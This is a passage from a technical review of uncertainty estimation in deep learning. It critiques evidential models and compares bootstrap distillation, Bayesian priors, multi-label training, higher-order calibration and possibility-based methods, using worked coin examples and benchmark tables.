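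Making the prior adjustable adds another setting that changes the reported uncertainty. In a ten-class problem with λ = 0.01, the same data give a fully trained prediction a vacuity of 10/110, or 9%, if the prior has strength 10, and 2/102, or 2%, if it has strength 2.

Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty doesn't vanish even with unlimited data. They call it distributional uncertainty, meaning the spread of the Dirichlet distribution for a network with fixed weights. In their scheme, epistemic uncertainty comes separately from not knowing the right weights, and an evidential model leaves it out. They therefore give up the claim that the 2023 result was about, that minimising the loss makes a model represent its own lack of knowledge, and their 2026 reformulation does not refute that result.

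### Putting the missing uncertainty back

Shen and colleagues also think that evidential models lack uncertainty about the weights, and they propose restoring it with bootstrap distillation. They draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data, and train an ordinary classifier on each. They then train one more network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits the 100 predictions for each input. Epistemic uncertainty measured this way fell steadily as the training data grew.

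The last network learns from a sample of probability distributions instead of single labels, so the 2023 theorems do not apply to it. Shen and colleagues also say that the theorems have limited applicability to standard evidential methods, because those methods minimise a KL divergence from a target distribution. This objection fails because the target for each example in the standard methods depends only on its one label, so the divergence is itself a second-order loss on a single outcome.

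Prediction still needs only one network and one forward pass, but the method requires training 100 networks first. It can use fewer, although detection of unfamiliar images improved as the number rose from 5 to 100, particularly on the harder data set.

Even here, the size of the spread depends partly on the designer's choices. Consider estimating a coin's bias from 100 tosses. Across fresh samples of 100, the proportion of heads for a fair coin has a standard deviation of 0.05. Across random subsets of 80 tosses drawn from the same 100, it is only about 0.025, because the subsets overlap so much. The spread across subsets shrinks with more data, as it should, but it is about half as wide as the reference distribution. Doubling it would correct this for a coin, but the correction is less obvious for a neural network, whose predictions also vary with the random initial weights.

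### Ranking unfamiliar inputs

The ranking defence has the best experimental support. Researchers usually test it by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images and computing the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Shen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on four sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows the AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs, with mutual information as the uncertainty score. Ensemble distillation works like bootstrap distillation, except that its 100 networks are all trained on the same data and differ only because training is random.

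| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, squared loss | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

Belief Matching does about as well as bootstrap distillation without training 100 extra networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the evidential methods do worse than ensemble distillation. Averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets, the squared loss scores 66.9%, Belief Matching 70.6% and ensemble distillation 75.7%.

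Evidential models also did well at detecting their own mistakes. On CIFAR-10, Belief Matching scored 90.1% and bootstrap distillation 90.3%. But this test used the entropy of the mean prediction as the uncertainty score, which any ordinary classifier can provide, so the result is not evidence for the second-order distribution.

It is puzzling that evidential models detect unfamiliar inputs well if the optimum assigns every familiar input the same total evidence. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing evidential models with energy-based detectors. An ordinary classifier computes a positive score for each class and divides by the sum to get probabilities. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the probabilities, so the sum can be used for something else. An energy-based detector is trained to make the sum large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. In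 an evidential model, the Dirichlet parameters are the scores, and their sum is the total evidence.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this reading. When they replaced the usual evidential loss with a plain squared error on the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, detection was about as good. The method's success therefore does not appear to come from the Bayesian form of the loss. Jürgens and colleagues similarly suggest that the scores may estimate how densely the training data cover a region, though they say this needs more research.

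The explanation also gives a reason for caution. Belief Matching is never trained on unfamiliar inputs, and its loss does not require the total evidence to be low for them, so whether it is low depends on how the network extrapolates. On simple two-dimensional data, Belief Matching could not distinguish familiar regions from unfamiliar ones at all.

The ranking can also depend on how one summarises Q. NatPN, an evidential model that estimates the density of the training data, scored 17.8% on the house numbers with mutual information, so it usually ranked the familiar images as more uncertain. With differential entropy computed from the same Dirichlet distributions, it scored 67.0%.

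### From a ranking to an amount

Jürgens and colleagues agree with the defenders that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative uncertainty, and think this probably explains why evidential models do well at it. Shen and colleagues also accept that these models are efficient detectors. A hospital could reasonably use such a model to send the 5% of scans with the highest uncertainty scores to a specialist, if it had first checked the ranking on scans like its own.

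But a good ranking does not show that the amounts of uncertainty are right. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of disease, and the doctor orders another test if the 95% interval for that chance extends above 70%. For the same patient and training data, the doctor's decision can depend on λ. At λ = 0.1, the optimal prediction is Beta(6, 6), whose interval runs from about 23% to 77%, so the doctor orders the test. At λ = 0.01, it is Beta(51, 51), whose interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so the doctor does not.

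Choosing λ for the best ranking does not solve this. Shen and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values consistently improved detection. At λ = 0.0001, the optimal prediction for the same patient has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, as if the model had been trained on the outcomes of 10,000 patients with the same scan.

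## What would make second-order predictions trustworthy

A model cannot learn how wide its second-order distribution should be from a loss on one outcome per input, so the width has to come from another source. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman would take it from a prior. Other researchers collect several labels for each input, test the width after training, or represent ignorance without a second-order distribution.

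### Calculating the spread from a prior

Bengs and colleagues suggest relying on a prior, which somebody has to choose but which removes the need for a loss that rewards an honest spread. A Bayesian calculates the spread from the prior and the data, so it shrinks as data accumulate, whereas the spread that minimizes an evidential loss doesn't.

Suppose a coin has a 70% chance of heads and three people start with different priors. The table gives each person's mean prediction, plus or minus one standard deviation.

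| Prior | Before any tosses | After 7 heads in 10 | After 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), favouring very biased coins | 0.50 ± 0.35 | 0.68 ± 0.13 | 0.700 ± 0.014 |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.700 ± 0.014 |
| Beta(50, 50), favouring nearly fair coins | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.682 ± 0.014 |

After ten tosses, the first two people nearly agree. The third person's spread is about one-third as wide, and their mean is almost four standard deviations below the true value of 0.7. After 1,000 tosses, all three report nearly the same spread, but the third person's mean is still more than one standard deviation too low.

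Beta(50, 50) can be a good prior. If the coin came from a mint whose coins are mostly close to fair, seven heads in ten tosses is probably luck. If the biases of the mint's coins follow Beta(50, 50), the third person's spread is exactly right on average over those coins. One could check this by testing many coins from the same mint. There is no comparable check for a prior over the weights of a large neural network, and Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe the choice as quite arbitrary.

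Hüllermeier has since followed the 2023 paper's advice in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), which cites the criticism of evidential learning as its reason for using a Bayesian approach. It uses ordinary proper losses to measure the spread of a posterior, not to train it. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which the expected loss would fall if the forecaster knew the true probabilities. With the bent coin and its flat Q, someone guessing heads or tails is wrong half the time. Knowing the bias would reduce this to a quarter of the time on average, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.25 under a loss that counts wrong guesses. Under the Brier loss it is 1/6. In the paper's experiments, the version based on the logarithmic loss was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the version that counts wrong guesses was best at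 choosing which examples to label next.

### Bias that the spread leaves out

Waegeman, another author of the 2023 paper, is less optimistic about the alternatives to evidential learning. He and his colleagues at Ghent argue that all the prominent methods, Bayesian ones included, miss part of the epistemic uncertainty. They split the expected loss of a trained model into three parts:

expected loss = aleatoric uncertainty + bias + variance

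The variance measures how much the model's predictions would change with a new training set or different random initial weights. The bias measures how far the average of those predictions is from the true probabilities. Both are epistemic, since better data or a better model could reduce them, but existing methods estimate only the variance. Measuring the bias would require knowing those true probabilities.

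For example, across many new sets of ten tosses, the mean prediction of the third person in the table averages 0.52 and varies little. Its average squared error is 0.033, almost all from bias, but the reported variance is only about 0.002. With the flat prior, the average squared error and the average reported variance are both about 0.016.

In regression, bias also inflates the aleatoric estimate. A network that predicts the noise level as well as the mean learns the average squared error, which is the true noise variance plus the squared error of its mean prediction. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this by training an ensemble of ten networks on artificial data from a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations, so on the left they all made similar errors. Because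 their predictions were similar, the epistemic estimate was low, and the errors were included in the aleatoric estimate instead.

Jiménez and colleagues then measured the full variance by training ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets. With 100 examples per dataset, this variance averaged 0.041. The ensemble's variance was only 0.007, because its members all share one dataset and so don't capture how predictions would change with another. Bias put the ensemble's mean prediction off by 0.147 on average. The square of that error, 0.022, is about three times the ensemble's variance.

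Jiménez and colleagues write that the estimates of all the methods they tested fall below this reference, but two methods in their table are above it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation, both approximations to Bayesian inference, gave average variances of 2.1 and 4.2, compared with the reference of 0.041. With 500 examples, they still gave 0.38 and 0.49, compared with 0.013. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, which looks unsafe for these two methods.

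A Bayesian can reply that a correct prior already accounts for bias. The third person's squared error, averaged over the mint's coins, equals the posterior variance. So the objection applies to wrong priors, wrong models and poor approximations, but all three are hard to rule out with neural networks.

### Two labels for the same input

The impossibility argument also assumes that the loss depends on a single outcome. Suppose instead that the forecaster predicts two tosses of the same coin. The chance of two heads is 1/4 if the coin is known to be fair, 1/3 if every bias is equally likely, and 1/2 if the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. This chance is the average of θ² under Q. Subtracting the squared mean, 1/4, gives the variance of Q, which is 0, 1/12 and 1/4 in the three cases.

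A strictly proper loss for the pair, such as the logarithmic loss, therefore rewards the forecaster for reporting the variance honestly. If the forecaster's belief is a Beta distribution, the loss also rewards reporting Q honestly, because the mean and variance determine the whole distribution. Without that restriction, pairs of tosses can't distinguish between beliefs with the same mean and variance. For example, a bias equally likely to be 0.21 or 0.79 has almost exactly the same mean and variance as a uniformly distributed one. Telling those two beliefs apart would take at least four tosses per coin.

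Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. They train a network to predict two independent labels for each input, and let it see the first label before it predicts the second. They call this cheating, by analogy with a student who looks at a neighbour's answer. An expert gains nothing from it. If P(y) is the predicted probability of label y, and P(y | y) is its probability once the first label has turned out to be y, the estimated variance is

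P(y) · (P(y | y) − P(y))

If a coin is known to be fair, seeing heads leaves the probability of heads on the next flip at 1/2, and the variance of Q is 0. If Q is flat, seeing heads raises that probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and the variance is the initial probability times the increase, 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the pair predictions are calibrated, meaning that pairs occur as often as predicted, this variance equals the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. If the variance is 0.0005, for example, the true probability can differ from the prediction by ten or more percentage points for at most 5% of such inputs. For two classes, they can also correct a miscalibrated model with a separate set of labelled pairs, and the resulting bounds need no assumptions about the true probabilities. They demonstrated this correction with a million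 pairs.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which more than 50 people labelled each image. The task was to predict what share of people chose each label. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's predicted variance with its actual squared error, summed over classes.

| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
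|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its predicted variance didn't change. The pair predictions tracked the increase. The evidential model's large error comes partly from poor mean predictions, since it classified only 88.5% of the original images correctly, while the other models classified about 94% correctly.

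Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π. Here they defined the model's confidence in a statement as the statement's probability divided by its probability after cheating. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, its confidence was 0.29 in the statement that the digit is six and 0.53 in the statement that it is even. One minus the confidence should be an upper bound on the rate of false statements, and it usually was.

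### More labels and higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels per example. It describes a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast. Either all the scans with this prediction are ambiguous, or half of them clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. One label per scan can't distinguish these cases, but if two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

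A model is higher-order calibrated if each second-order distribution Q it predicts matches the actual distribution of true probabilities among all the inputs that receive that Q. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, however the data arise, such a model's aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over those inputs. With k labels per input, a model can learn roughly the first k moments of the distribution. Two labels are enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty when both are defined using the Brier loss.

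Bengs and colleagues note that the losses Murphy and Staël von Holstein considered in 1971 compare a second-order report Q with a first-order distribution p, not with an outcome. If p were observed, the negative logarithm of the density that Q assigns to it would be a strictly proper loss, just as log loss is for outcomes in first-order prediction. Collecting more labels for each input brings us closer to this limiting case. The share of heads in k tosses of a fair coin typically differs from one half by about 0.5/√k, and Ahdritz and colleagues prove that calibration on k labels approaches full higher-order calibration at the same 1/√k rate.

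But extra labels can be expensive or impossible to get. For one of Ahdritz and colleagues' methods, the data requirement grows as the number of classes raised to the number of labels per example. With ten classes, that is 100 for two labels and ten billion for ten. They also point out that a patient's health outcome happens only once. A second doctor can give another opinion on a scan, but then the model learns the distribution of opinions, not outcomes. The labels must also be independent. If the second doctor copies the first, every ambiguous scan gets two matching labels, and the model will mistake aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic.

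### Which population the spread describes

The 2023 paper's objection is that the true p for an input is constant, so there is nothing to sample from Q. This is correct for a single input. If a model is trained on unlimited pairs of tosses from one recognisable coin with a 70% chance of heads, two heads come up 49% of the time, which is exactly 0.7 squared, so the estimated variance of p is zero.

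In the work that uses several labels per input, p varies across inputs that the model does not distinguish. An example is a bag of identical-looking coins, half two-headed and half two-tailed. Each coin has a fixed probability of heads, but this probability differs between coins, so Q describes the contents of the bag. This Q has a ground truth, and tossing the same coin twice provides evidence about it. The 2023 paper's objection therefore doesn't apply, but Q now describes a group of inputs rather than a forecaster's belief.

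That fact covers whatever the model fails to distinguish, but not the uncertainty that comes from having few training examples, which people usually also count as epistemic. Suppose someone tosses one coin ten times, in five pairs, and gets HH, HH, HT, HT and TH. The share of heads is 0.7 and the share of double heads is 0.4, so the estimated variance is 0.4 − 0.49 = −0.09. A Bayesian with a flat prior would report a variance of 0.017. Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage negative variances, because their networks sometimes produced them on their small image dataset.

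The guarantees also hold only on average, over inputs like those in the calibration data. They do not cover scans from a new type of machine, for which a hospital might most want a warning.

### Testing the spread after training

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, leaves training unchanged and proposes a test for two-class models that works with one label per input. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same Q, the share of positive outcomes equals the mean of Q. Hoarau shows that this is equivalent to requiring the average squared distance between that share and the probabilities drawn from Q to equal the variance of Q. The proposed error measure is the average gap between these two quantities.

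The condition seems to check whether the variance is right, but the algebra in Hoarau's own proof shows that it doesn't. If r is the share of positive outcomes, m the mean of Q and V its variance, the average squared distance is

(r − m)² + V

Subtracting V leaves (r − m)², which doesn't depend on the spread. A model that reports Beta(6, 6) for every fair coin therefore has the same error, zero, as one that reports Beta(5000, 5000).

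Hoarau's test can detect errors in the mean that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose a model gives every patient a 70% chance of disease, with a narrow Q for half of them and a wide Q for the rest. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second have the disease, the model passes an ordinary calibration test but has an error of 0.01 on Hoarau's. This can't happen in an epistemically calibrated model because, as Hoarau proves, the spread of its Q adds no information about the outcome once the mean is known. He concludes that users can trust such a model locally, despite the bias that Jiménez and colleagues describe, but this trust is justified only for the mean.

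In practice few inputs receive exactly the same Q, so Hoarau groups inputs with similar predictions, and the spread no longer cancels completely. Suppose two decision trees predict 0.4 and 0.6 for one input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for another in the same group, where half the outcomes are positive. The mean is right for both inputs. Each tree also averages 0.5 over the group, which matches the outcomes, but the reported variance is 0.01, so the measured error is 0.01. The measure therefore penalises disagreement that changes direction from one input to the next, whether or not its size is appropriate.

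It may partly explain why random forests, which average many decision trees, did badly in Hoarau's benchmark. On ten yes-or-no tasks made from CIFAR-10, the forests had an error of about 0.04, compared with 0.01 or less for deep ensembles and for two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network. Bayesian logistic regression had an error of 0.00 on nine tasks and 0.24 on the tenth. The benchmark did not include evidential deep learning.

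### Sets of distributions and possibility functions

Some researchers think a second-order distribution is the wrong way to represent ignorance, because even a uniform Q specifies exactly how likely each bias is. A credal set, which is a convex set of first-order distributions, avoids this. Someone who knows nothing about the bent coin can report that the chance of heads is between 0 and 1. A possibility function instead gives each p a plausibility between 0 and 1, with at least one p at 1, and represents total ignorance by giving every p a plausibility of 1.

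Changing how uncertainty is represented doesn't remove the problem of training on single labels. Whether the prediction is a distribution, a set or a possibility function, its average loss still depends on the proportion of heads and not on the number of tosses.

Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, train a network to output a possibility function with Dirichlet-style parameters, and report results that match or beat other second-order predictors. Their loss, like evidential losses, has a main term and a regulariser with weight λ. For a fair coin, minimising the main term alone pushes the evidence up without limit. With the regulariser in their published pseudocode, the loss is lowest when the parameters for each side are about 5 at λ = 0.001 and about 50 at λ = 0.000001, regardless of how many times the coin has been tossed.
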